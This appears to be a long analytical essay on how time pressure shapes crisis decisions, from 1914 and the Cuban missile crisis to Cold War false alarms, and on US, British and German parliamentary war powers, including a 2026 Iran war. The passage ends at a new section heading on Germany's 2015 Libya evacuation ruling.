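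On the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing. They discussed a strike on the missiles alone, a wider strike that included airfields, and an invasion. Kennedy said they would certainly take out the missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, raised the possibility of a blockade that evening, but few pursued it. On 18 October the group learned of sites for longer-range missiles, which made the threat look worse. George Ball, the under secretary of state, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, argued that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor. By that night most of the group preferred a blockade.

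On 19 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff still urged the president to bomb, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had moved towards an air strike overnight. Kennedy settled on the blockade on 20 October. The next day the head of the air force's Tactical Air Command told him that even a large strike was not certain to destroy every missile, which confirmed his choice.

Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. The recordings make this plausible. If the group had decided on the first afternoon, it might well have chosen an air strike. The consequences could have been enormous, since the Soviet force in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about.

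But time alone doesn't explain the change, since the Joint Chiefs had the same days to think and kept their position. The delay let Kennedy hear objections to his first preference, question the air force about its estimates, and work out a measure that left the air strike available for later. He and his advisers could do this because they met in secret, so neither Congress nor the Soviet government was demanding a response. A week of meetings in which nobody challenged the president would probably still have led to an air strike.

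| | July 1914 | October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| From first event to outcome | 37 days, from the assassination to Britain's entry | 13 days, from Kennedy's briefing to the Soviet agreement to withdraw |
| Who set the tightest deadline | Austria-Hungary, with its 48-hour ultimatum | Mainly Kennedy, who expected the secret to leak and the missiles to become ready |
| Effect of the early days | Austria-Hungary prepared its ultimatum while most other leaders expected the crisis to pass | Advisers argued over several options |
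| Option that kept later choices open | Mediation, which leaders discussed but did not adopt | Blockade |

Holsti found that time pressure rose in both crises, but the one with more total time ended in war and the other did not. Time still matters, but these cases suggest that leaders benefit from it only when they already treat the problem as serious and have a group willing to argue.

Kennedy's record with longer deliberation supports this. After taking office in January 1961, he had about 11 weeks to consider the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. He held repeated meetings and changed the landing site, but his advisers left the plan's main assumptions largely unchallenged, and Cuban forces defeated the invasion within three days. He did far better in the Cuban missile crisis, when he had many of the same advisers but only six days to deliberate.

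Delay can also do direct harm. According to a Global Observatory discussion of Heidi Hardt's book *Time to React*, international organisations sometimes take more than a year to respond to conflict. Rwanda is a well-known example. The killing there began in April 1994, and hundreds of thousands of people died in about 100 days. Governments had time to deliberate throughout, but the UN Security Council first cut its peacekeeping force and did not approve a larger one until mid-May. The larger force then took months to arrive.

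### Three false alarms

Cabinet crises last days or weeks, so they provide little evidence about decisions that must be made in minutes. Cold War warning failures are a closer comparison.

On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and found that none had detected a launch.

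On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then about 200, and the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's officers checked the sensors, which had detected no missiles. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. It was probably during this alarm that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at about 3 a.m. to say that Soviet missiles were on their way. According to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when he learned in another call that it was a mistake.

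The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to judge. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had roughly five minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Ground radar could not confirm it because any missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm. In later interviews he said that he hadn't been certain, but that he didn't trust the new system and that a real American attack would not begin with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

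In all three cases, people with a few minutes to decide got the right answer. In the two American alarms, the officers had a narrow question, a second source of evidence, and a procedure for checking it, which suggests why short decision times need not be disastrous. Petrov had to rely on his knowledge of how an attack ought to look, which resembles how experts work in studies of "naturalistic decision making." The Psychologist reports that time pressure can push experts into accurate intuitive pattern-matching, while people without a deadline may put off hard choices because they expect to regret them.

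That is more reassuring about warning officers than about presidents. Experts learn patterns by seeing many cases and finding out whether they were right, and no president has had that kind of practice with nuclear attack. None of these alarms required a head of government to decide anything, because subordinates identified the error first. Three alarms that ended well are also a poor guide to the failure rate, because few people might have survived to study one that led to nuclear war.

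### Experiments with a clock

Laboratory studies avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly assign who gets less time. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States. In the scenario, a hostile state without nuclear weapons had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour and ignored an American demand to withdraw. Its army was half as strong as US forces in the region. Participants could continue with diplomacy or order air strikes.

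The researchers told half of the participants to try to choose within 15 seconds. The others had to wait at least 30 seconds and were told to weigh the pros and cons. The fast group took 7 seconds on average and the slow group 43. The estimated probability of choosing air strikes was 28% in the fast group and 21% in the slow group, so haste multiplied the odds by 1.48. Reminding participants that they had already threatened military consequences multiplied the odds by about 1.65, but the difference between this effect and that of haste was not statistically significant. The effect of haste did not vary measurably with education, political ideology or general hawkishness.

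A difference of seven percentage points matters when the choice is whether to start bombing, but most people in the fast group still chose diplomacy. The experiment had no group that answered at its own pace, so it can't show whether haste made people more aggressive or the instruction to reflect made them less aggressive. The scenario also had no correct answer. Air strikes are more violent than talks, but whether they are a worse decision depends on what the challenger would have done next.

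Older experiments measured accuracy more directly. In work published in 1988, the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which information they looked at. With 25 seconds to choose, people mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective about what they looked at. With 15 seconds, they also changed their method, comparing the gambles on a few important features instead of evaluating each one as a whole. In some problems these shortcuts were nearly as good as full calculation, so changing method was partly a sensible way to adapt.

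It is unclear how far any of this applies to leaders. Rathbun and colleagues say that they used the timer to elicit intuition, and that they make no claim about how quickly real decisions are made. They also looked for the pattern among officials by analysing 300 volumes of US foreign policy documents from the Cold War, more than 142 million words. Words suggesting intuition were more closely associated with words about deterrence, while words suggesting deliberation were closer to words about cooperation. This makes it less likely that the pattern exists only among survey participants, but it does not show how much time the officials had.

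Advisers may not catch a leader's hasty mistake. Rathbun and colleagues cite research finding that biases towards hawkish choices persist in groups and may get worse, and that records of US National Security Council meetings and informal presidential discussions show hawks tending to prevail. Hawks did not prevail in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but that took several days of argument.

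### Is there a threshold?

None of this evidence supports a single number of minutes below which judgment fails. Paul quotes a more useful rule from the political scientist John Oneal, who considered time short when carrying out the preferred course would take nearly as long as the time available, or longer. What counts is the ratio:

time available ÷ time needed

The smaller Oneal's ratio of time available to time needed, the more severe the crisis. Russian leaders in 1914 had days, but they believed their army needed weeks to mobilise, so they felt they had to start at once. Kennedy also had days, but his navy could set up a blockade quickly. The ratio counts only the time needed to act, but the same reasoning applies to the time needed to think. Five or six minutes were enough to check a warning against other sensors, and choosing between two known options may take little longer if someone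 has prepared them well. Finding a new option and getting people to drop their first preference took Kennedy's group about four days.

If there is a threshold below which decisions get worse, it therefore depends on the task and on how much of it the leader's staff have done beforehand. The experiments show that people change how they decide when they have only seconds, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests that the option leaders prefer on the first day can be dangerous. There is least evidence about decisions made in between about ten minutes and one day, which is how long leaders would often have to decide whether to retaliate for a single attack.

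## Congress and the power to start and stop a war

Congress can rarely decide anything within a day, because its 535 members have to meet, debate and vote. If faster operations weaken political control, Congress should therefore lose its share first. The 2026 war with Iran is a test of that prediction. As the war continued, Congress voted on it 21 times between 28 February, when the first strikes took place, and 19 November, according to a New York Times count reported in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026).

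### The War Powers Resolution, step by step

The US Constitution divides war powers between Congress and the president. Congress declares war and raises and funds the armed forces, and the president commands them. An early draft in 1787 let Congress "make" war, but the delegates changed the word to "declare", partly to leave the president free to repel a sudden attack. In the Prize Cases of 1863, about Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, the Supreme Court accepted that exception but said that a president has no power to start a war.

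Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, to regain a share in decisions that presidents had been making alone. Its main steps are:

1. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities.
2. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
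3. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of that report, or of the day the report was due if that is earlier.
4. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the safety of the troops requires it while they withdraw.
5. Under section 5(c), Congress can order the forces out at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president doesn't sign.

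Anderson (2026) points out in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that a president who takes the full 48 hours to report can fight for 62 days. The 60-day limit was meant to work even if Congress did nothing. The consultation duty is much weaker because the law sets no penalty for ignoring it.

Section 5(c) lost most of its force ten years later. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. No court has ruled on section 5(c) itself, but most lawyers think it fails for the same reason. Congress responded that year with a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions ordering a withdrawal. A joint resolution has the force of law, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Just Security's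 *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* calls this a complete inversion of the constitutional design, since a president was supposed to need a majority in Congress to start a war and Congress now needs a supermajority to stop one.

Even the original 1973 procedure was slow. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains that a committee has 15 days to report a concurrent resolution and its chamber has three more to vote, after which the other chamber gets the same. The process can take up to 36 days, or 48 if the chambers pass different versions and have to reconcile them. Congress can move faster, but the lawmakers who wrote the procedure evidently expected to have weeks.

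### Hostilities and the safety of American troops

The 60-day clock depends on the word "hostilities", which the law doesn't define. The House committee that worked on the bill chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and wanted it to cover confrontations where nobody had fired yet but there was a clear danger that someone would. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower reading, in which US units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units.

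Later administrations narrowed the definition of hostilities further by considering whether the enemy could shoot back. When the 60 days ran out during the 2011 NATO air campaign in Libya, Barack Obama's administration argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities because US forces had a limited, supporting mission and faced little danger, escalation was unlikely without ground troops, and US air strikes were limited, with some carried out by Predator drones against individual targets. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions for the executive branch, disagreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also disagreed and approved a text stating that the operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities.

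Donald Trump's administration went further in November 2025 to justify its continuing strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. An official told the Washington Post that the War Powers Resolution concerned placing US service members in harm's way. Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. But Trump had reported the first strike, on 2 September, under the resolution. Just Security argues that he could only have done so because he considered it hostilities, and that nothing about the strikes had changed since.

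Both readings measure hostilities by the danger to Americans and largely leave out what Americans do to other people. The boat-strike argument rests almost entirely on this measure, while the Libya argument combined it with other factors.

### Wars that put machines in danger

In a 2015 article, *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor and former army lawyer, argued that drones, cyber tools and other new weapons would let presidents use force without triggering the resolution, because its two key terms, "armed forces" and "hostilities", are based on the idea that people go somewhere to fight. He thought Congress would have to broaden both terms.

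The boat strikes support his argument, since on the administration's reading, the War Powers Resolution's clock is less likely to start when machines do more of the fighting, however many people they kill. Cyber operations fit the resolution even less well, because an operator who never leaves an office in Maryland is difficult to describe as "introduced" into anything. Matthew Waxman, in *Cyberattacks and the Constitution* (2020), doubted that cyberattacks alone are usually exercises of war powers. He thought Congress had strong grounds to regulate them under its other powers, which would mean passing separate laws such as those on notification of cyber operations.

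Congress has closed part of the gap. Since 2023 the president has had to report any incident in which US forces take part in an attack, whether offensive or defensive, even if the War Powers Resolution doesn't require a report. But this requirement doesn't start the resolution's 60-day countdown for ending unauthorized hostilities, and it still applies only when the armed forces are involved.

This way of avoiding the law also works less well against stronger enemies, because a state that can't reach American drone crews can often reach American bases. Thirteen US service members had died in the Iran war by early May and 23 by November, so the administration could hardly argue that its forces were out of danger, and it needed a different argument. A president is more likely to avoid the law by using machines in a long, low-level campaign against people who can't hit back.

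#### When a machine fires first

Law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024) that if an autonomous system's act of self-defence starts a war, the state has in effect delegated the decision to go to war to a machine, and no legislature has had a chance to consider it.

American legal practice could make this worse. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* describes a 1980 Office of Legal Counsel opinion suggesting that strictly defensive action might not count as introducing forces into hostilities. Joe Biden's administration applied this idea to its operations against the Houthis in Yemen. In May 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said of a naval mission near Iran that there would be no shooting "unless we're shot at first". An autonomous defence system that fires only when attacked would fit that description well. It could start a war,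 and the government's lawyers could still argue that the 60-day clock had not begun.

One objection is that human commanders already have standing authority to defend their units, so a destroyer's crew does not need to ask Congress before shooting down a missile. An autonomous system changes who judges that an attack is under way, but Congress did not vote on that judgment before either. Another objection is that one exchange of fire rarely becomes a war unless leaders choose to continue. In early May, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since a ceasefire in April. He described these clashes as below the threshold of restarting major combat, and major combat did not restart that month.

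These objections work well for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. They are weaker for a system that strikes back at the attacker's territory or networks, because a large, mistaken first response could leave the other side's leaders with little reason to stop. A ship's captain can also hold fire when something looks odd. Deeks's concern therefore depends heavily on how much force the system can use before a person checks what it is doing.

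#### Fighting a major power

Anderson describes the executive branch's constitutional theory for using force without Congress as a two-part test. The president must reasonably find that force would serve sufficiently important national interests. The operation's "nature, scope, and duration" must also fall short of a war, which generally means long and substantial fighting that exposes US personnel to significant risk.

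This test suits a few nights of air strikes on a weak country, but it fits badly with a conflict between the United States and China or Russia, where duration is a poor measure of the danger. Two nuclear powers could do catastrophic damage in an afternoon, and no lawyer could reliably forecast the scope of the first strike. The doctrine leaves some room to consider the risk of escalation. When the Office of Legal Counsel defended the 2018 strikes on Syria, where Russian forces were present, it counted the efforts to avoid escalation in the president's favour. By the same logic, a deliberate first strike on a major power should need a vote in Congress.

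But Anderson notes that the executive branch has sometimes suggested that these limits may not apply in national self-defence. A war between major powers could easily begin with an attack on US forces, or with something that looked like one on a screen. Congress could then lose its say over the kind of war that would do the most damage.

### What Congress did about Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, which put the 60-day limit at 1 May. Early attempts in Congress to stop the war failed, mostly on party lines. In a March vote, 47 senators supported stopping it. Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian oil exports.

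On 1 May, the last day allowed, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". But the same day he told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war". A US destroyer had also disabled an Iranian-flagged ship with gunfire on 19 April so that marines could seize it. The blockade was still in force, and the Supreme Court had treated a blockade as proof of war in the Prize Cases.

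Earlier presidents had also argued that the clock could stop. Ronald Reagan reported clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as a series of separate incidents, and Biden did the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias. Anderson thinks Trump stretched the argument further, because earlier presidents mostly used it when they could plausibly call each action independent, while Trump kept threatening to resume this war at a moment's notice. The law also covers imminent hostilities, so a pause in the firing alone should not stop the clock.

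Support for stopping the war grew after the deadline passed. Republican Senator Susan Collins changed her vote, citing the deadline. The table shows the main votes from mid-April. The later Senate tallies come from IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Chamber | Type of resolution | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | Concurrent | 213–214 | Failed |
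| 30 April | Senate | Joint | 47–50 | Failed |
| 19 May | Senate | Joint | 50–47 | Left committee, a first step only |
| 3 June | House | Concurrent | 215–208 | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | Concurrent, already through the House | 50–48 | Adopted |
| 23 July | House | Concurrent | 214–208 | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | Similar to the House's | 47–49 | Failed |
| 15 September | House | Concurrent | 220–204 | Passed |
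| 24 September | Senate | Concurrent | 49–50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | Concurrent, passed by the House in September | 48–51 | Failed |

The 23 June vote came 115 days after the first strikes. According to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*, no measure of this kind had ever passed both chambers. The resolution had little practical effect. The next day Trump berated Republican senators at a closed lunch, and the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have been legally binding if enacted. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that two Republicans switched sides, saying they wanted to give room to talks that had followed a memorandum between the two governments that month.

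POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped* reports that strikes resumed nine days after the memorandum was signed, which would put them no later than the first days of July. US forces launched another wave of strikes on 7 July, after Iran hit commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. On 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire "OVER" and sent Congress a new report, which under the administration's theory started a new 60-day clock.

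Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at a hearing that this let a president stop the clock just when it became "legally inconvenient". Hegseth replied that the president's constitutional powers were enough on their own, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026). If he was right, the clock hardly mattered. The war also continued past the second limit, which fell around 8 September. A week later the House voted for the third time to end it, with seven Republicans in favour, as Associated Press' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reports.

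#### Whether the June resolution had any legal effect

On 23 July the White House reminded lawmakers that such resolutions don't have the force of law, according to the Associated Press's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). Anderson had argued in June that they can still have legal effects. Presidents have often used force without Congress's approval, and Congress has let them. The executive branch bases much of its claim to that power on this history. A resolution adopted by both chambers is strong evidence that Congress does not accept it this time. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel seizure case of 1952 that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against even the implied will of Congress.

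Judges have usually declined to hear war powers cases, but several have suggested that they might step in if Congress as an institution clearly opposed the president. A plaintiff would still have to show a personal injury. Anderson thinks service members who face deployment have the strongest claim, though suing could hurt their careers. The argument for judicial intervention is serious, but the Senate weakened it by later rejecting similar measures in July, September and November, since a court could treat those votes as evidence that Congress did not clearly oppose the president.

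#### After the midterm elections

Voters gave Democrats control of both chambers on 3 November, and many saw the war's unpopularity as one reason. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, warns that Democrats will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster on their own and will fall far short of the number needed to override a veto. They will need legislation that Trump wants badly enough to sign despite the limits in it.

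The next opportunity was the expiry of federal funding on 11 December. Zengerle's *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?* (2026) reports that Trump had asked for $67 billion for the war on top of a much larger defense budget. On 24 November he told the New York Post that the war was "funded" through January, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026). The same article cites a New York Times report that he was considering a new round of extensive strikes.

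### Did machine speed sideline Congress?

The record mostly suggests that Congress had time to act before the war began. Lawmakers had texts ready long before the first strike. In June 2025, around the time of an earlier round of US strikes, Republican Thomas Massie and Democrat Ro Khanna introduced a House resolution against unauthorized war with Iran, and the Senate rejected a similar measure that month. Brookings' *Using military force in Iran domestic and international law questions* summarizes a session whose readings include an expert discussion from 21 February 2026 on whether an attack would be lawful. The bombing began a week later. Congress took only three days to authorize force after September 11, 2001, so Trump had time to ask for a vote.

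The best defence of his choice is that it preserved surprise, since a public debate might have sent Khamenei, the attackers' most important target, into hiding. But secrecy has been a reason for keeping legislatures out of war plans for centuries, and it doesn't depend on fast software. Congress could also have authorized force in general terms without setting a date, as it did for Iraq five months before that invasion.

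After the war started, party loyalty, the threat of a veto and the administration's reading of the word "hostilities" held Congress back. These obstacles would have been just as large if US forces had taken twice as long to find each target.

Speed did matter in one respect, because the opening campaign ended more than three weeks before the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. It lasted 38 days, from 28 February to 7 April, and a president who obeyed that law to the letter could have fought all of it without a vote. Even the 36-day procedure of 1973, if lawmakers had begun it on the first day and met every deadline, would have produced a concurrent resolution only two days before the ceasefire. As campaigns get shorter, a 60-day limit constrains less of the fighting. This effect of tempo works over weeks, however, and Congress could correct it with an earlier deadline.

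### Reforms that could work within hours

Most proposals to repair the War Powers Resolution would change what happens after the first few weeks of a war. Just Security recommends defining "hostilities", shortening the time limit significantly and enforcing it with mandatory funding cut-offs. A bipartisan Senate bill of 2021, the National Security Powers Act, would have cut the limit to 20 days. In the Iran war, a 20-day limit would have expired on 22 March, 16 days before the ceasefire. It would have made no difference on the first night, but it could have ended the opening campaign early if Trump had obeyed it.

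An automatic funding cut-off has the same problem, because it takes effect only when the deadline passes. On the first day of a war, forces use missiles and fuel that Congress paid for years earlier. A cut-off also needs a clear trigger, since an administration that says hostilities have ended will also say that the cut-off doesn't apply. The definition of hostilities is therefore at least as important as the cut-off itself.

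Congress's control of funding gives it more influence the longer a war lasts. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the Iran war at more than $38 billion by 1 August, with another $2 billion to $3 billion to come each month. Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 by cutting off funds. But approving money can also weaken its position, because the approval may be taken as authorization for the war. The Justice Department had argued this over Kosovo, and when Murkowski asked Hegseth whether extra money for the Iran war might count as authorization, he said he would have to ask the Pentagon's lawyers. Speakers at the Brookings session recommended that Congress state explicitly in such funding bills that they do not authorize the war.

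Giving Congress the right to sue would help even less in a fast war, because a court case takes months.

Consultation is the only step in the 1973 War Powers Resolution that comes before the fighting. In 2008, a commission led by two former secretaries of state, James Baker and Warren Christopher, proposed a standing committee of congressional leaders whom the president would have to consult. Such a small group could join a secure call within an hour. It could raise objections and ask questions that the president's staff might avoid, but it couldn't refuse consent on behalf of Congress.

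Congress can refuse a war in its first hours only if it has legislated before the war begins. Khanna and his fellow Democrat Yassamin Ansari said in November that they would oppose any funding bill that didn't forbid spending on offensive operations in Iran. Such a ban would apply from the first minute of a war. It would also bind lower-level officials, because the Antideficiency Act makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, although prosecutors have apparently never used it. The ban would have to allow self-defence, so it would do little about the automated response that worries Deeks, or about a president who described an attack as defensive. Congress would also have to foresee which war to forbid, although it did foresee one with Iran.

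## Parliamentary approval in the United Kingdom and Germany

Germany normally requires its parliament to approve a military deployment in advance, while Britain leaves the decision to the prime minister. Both countries make an exception for emergencies, so parliament's control depends largely on who judges that an emergency exists and what parliament can do after the forces have acted.

### The British convention and its emergency exception

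In Britain, the power to go to war formally belongs to the monarch, but in practice the prime minister and cabinet use it. It is part of the royal prerogative, the powers that governments hold from the Crown rather than from an act of Parliament. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* confirms that a prime minister can legally act without MPs' approval. Parliament approves funding for the armed forces, but for most of British history it debated wars without deciding whether to fight them.

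Tony Blair broke with this in March 2003, when he asked the House of Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq before it began. *‘Unconventional Practices’*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that many of his own MPs opposed the war, so he promised to resign if he lost and relied on Conservative votes to win. In 2011 the government accepted that a convention, a political rule that courts don't enforce, had developed. The Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own procedures, records that the Commons should have an opportunity to debate the matter before troops are committed, "except when there was an emergency and such action would not be appropriate". This leaves the government wide discretion, because the wording doesn't mention a vote and ministers decide what counts as an emergency.

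The table shows how prime ministers have applied the convention. The tallies for 2011 to 2014 come from the House of Commons Library (2015).

| Date | Action | Commons vote |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Invasion of Iraq | Approved beforehand, 412–149 |
| March 2011 | Air campaign in Libya | Approved on the third day, 557–13 |
| August 2013 | Strikes on the Syrian government | Rejected beforehand, 272–285 |
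| September 2014 | Strikes on Islamic State in Iraq | Approved beforehand, 524–43 |
| December 2015 | Strikes on Islamic State in Syria | Approved beforehand, 397–223 |
| April 2018 | Strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites | None beforehand |
| January 2024 | Strikes on the Houthis in Yemen | None beforehand |

David Cameron was the first prime minister since 1782 to lose a vote on military action, according to Strong, who studies Parliament's war powers. Cameron could legally have bombed Syria anyway, but he accepted the result. Strong and many other observers thought at the time that a new constitutional convention had emerged.

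Cameron and Theresa May each had to respond to a chemical attack on Syrian civilians while MPs were on holiday. In 2013 Cameron recalled Parliament, which voted eight days after the attack. In April 2018 May did not recall it before acting. British aircraft struck seven days after the attack, and she told MPs about the strikes the following Monday. She said the emergency ruled out consulting them first, but she had about as much time as Cameron, so time pressure can't explain why they acted differently.

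Rishi Sunak had a somewhat better claim to urgency in January 2024. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking merchant ships since November, but attacked a Royal Navy ship only days before the British and American strikes. Sunak briefed the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, in advance and reported to the Commons after the weekend. In a Lords debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2024), the government's leader in the Lords said that the decision whether to consult Parliament depended critically on the safety of British and allied forces. Their safety is a good reason to keep the hour of an attack secret, but a weaker reason not to debate whether to attack at all, since the allies had already given the Houthis a public ultimatum.

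RUSI attributes the pattern to domestic politics. Blair and Cameron held votes when their authority was weak, and later prime ministers skipped them when they expected to win anyway. This explains May's decision less well because she led a minority government, but she too was probably making a political judgment.

### British bases and the 2026 war with Iran

Britain took no part in the first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Prime Minister Starmer had refused an American request to use British bases for them. On Sunday 1 March, he agreed to let the United States fly from RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, but only to defend Britain's allies in the region. In *PM statement on Iran*, Starmer (2026) pointed to Iranian attacks on countries that had not attacked Iran and to the 200,000 or more British citizens in the region. He said Parliament would not vote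 on Britain's actions so far because they were defensive, PoliticsHome reported.

On 20 March the government said that its permission for the US to use British bases also covered strikes on missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It published a summary of its legal advice, which relied on self-defence. The next Monday the MP Ayoub Khan asked the defence secretary, John Healey, for a debate in which members could vote on the use of the bases (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Liberal Democrats demanded a vote on the terms of the agreement the same day, in *Starmer permission for US use of British bases must have Parliamentary vote* (2026). In July Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the permission in place, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *PM Burnham approves continued US use of UK bases for aggression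 against Iran* (2026).

Urgency is a fair reason for making the first decision without a vote, because Iranian missiles were already landing. It hardly applies to the second, which came nearly three weeks into the war, or to Burnham's, which came nearly five months in. Starmer mainly argued, however, that defensive action doesn't need a vote. The Cabinet Manual mentions emergencies but has no general exception for defensive action, though it refers to committing troops and doesn't mention lending bases.

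The defensive label is also hard to apply to real targets. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) warns that separating the defence of allies from the wider war may be unrealistic once fighting is under way. Destroying a launcher protects a tanker in the strait but also weakens Iran in the wider war. A US crew may have only minutes to choose such a target, so British control depends heavily on the terms ministers set before takeoff.

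### Should Britain have a war powers statute?

Supporters of a statute say that prime ministers can reinterpret a convention whenever it becomes inconvenient. The Liberal Democrats point out that Starmer once backed legislation to give Parliament a formal role. The party's polling during the Iran war found that 57% of Britons wanted a parliamentary vote before any British military intervention in Iran, and 24% did not. A Commons committee also favoured prior approval in *Parliament's role in authorising the use of military force should be strengthened* (2019), as long as the government could still act when it had to.

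Gordon Brown's government considered a statute and concluded in 2009 that it would be either too broad to constrain anyone or too rigid to use. RUSI adds that a government with enough votes to ignore the convention could also repeal a statute, and that American presidents have found ways around their own statute.

The repeal argument is weaker than it looks, because a government usually can't repeal an act in the first days of a crisis, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year. A statute would also let judges rule on whether the government had followed it. A more serious problem is deciding what counts as "armed conflict", "deployment" or "emergency". The American dispute over "hostilities" shows how much freedom a vague term can give a government.

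Several MPs introduced bills in the parliamentary session that began in 2024. Richard Foord's, UK Parliament's *Military Action Bill* (2025), would require approval for deployments for armed conflict, with exemptions for emergencies and treaty obligations and a procedure for approval afterwards. Calum Miller's *Armed Forces (Deployment Outside the UK) Bill* has a similar design. Two others respond more directly to the dispute over bases:

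- Jeremy Corbyn's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* would require approval for other countries' use of British bases in armed conflict, and would make ministers withdraw permission if Parliament refused.
- The *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* would make ministers publish their reasons, a legal assessment and an assessment of whether the objective is achievable, then win a Commons vote before forces deploy. The same rules would apply to foreign forces using British bases.

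Backbench bills like these rarely get enough debating time to become law. But the first three include emergency exemptions, which counter the claim that a statute would stop Britain from reacting quickly. The remaining question is who would check that an emergency was real.

### How Germany's consent rule works

In Germany, courts can review whether a military deployment needs parliamentary approval. The Federal Constitutional Court held in July 1994, in a ruling on German participation in NATO and UN missions, that armed deployments abroad generally need advance approval from the Bundestag, the elected federal parliament. The constitution, called the Basic Law, doesn't state this rule outright, so the court derived it from the constitution as a whole. The court calls the armed forces a "parliamentary army", though the Bundestag can only refuse a deployment, not order one.

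Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 requires the government's request to state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but not amend it. For minor deployments, such as a reconnaissance team, the government can circulate the request, and approval takes effect after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a debate. This simplified procedure saves debating time but isn't meant for emergencies. The Bundestag has approved deployments by vote in less than seven days. In December 2015 it approved up to 1,200 soldiers for the campaign against Islamic State three days after the cabinet did.

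When danger is imminent, the German government can act before the Bundestag approves. It must keep the Bundestag informed, seek approval promptly, and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. The same rules apply to rescuing people whose lives a public debate would endanger.

In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court settled what counts as an armed deployment. The case concerned NATO surveillance aircraft with partly German crews, sent to watch the airspace over Turkey in 2003 as war in Iraq approached. Gerhard Schröder's government called the flights routine and didn't ask the Bundestag for a vote. The court ruled that it should have. The Bundestag must consent when the circumstances create a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict, and judges can fully review whether that expectation existed. The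 soldiers don't have to carry weapons themselves, since supplying information that guides other people's weapons can be enough.

### The 2015 ruling on the Libya evacuation

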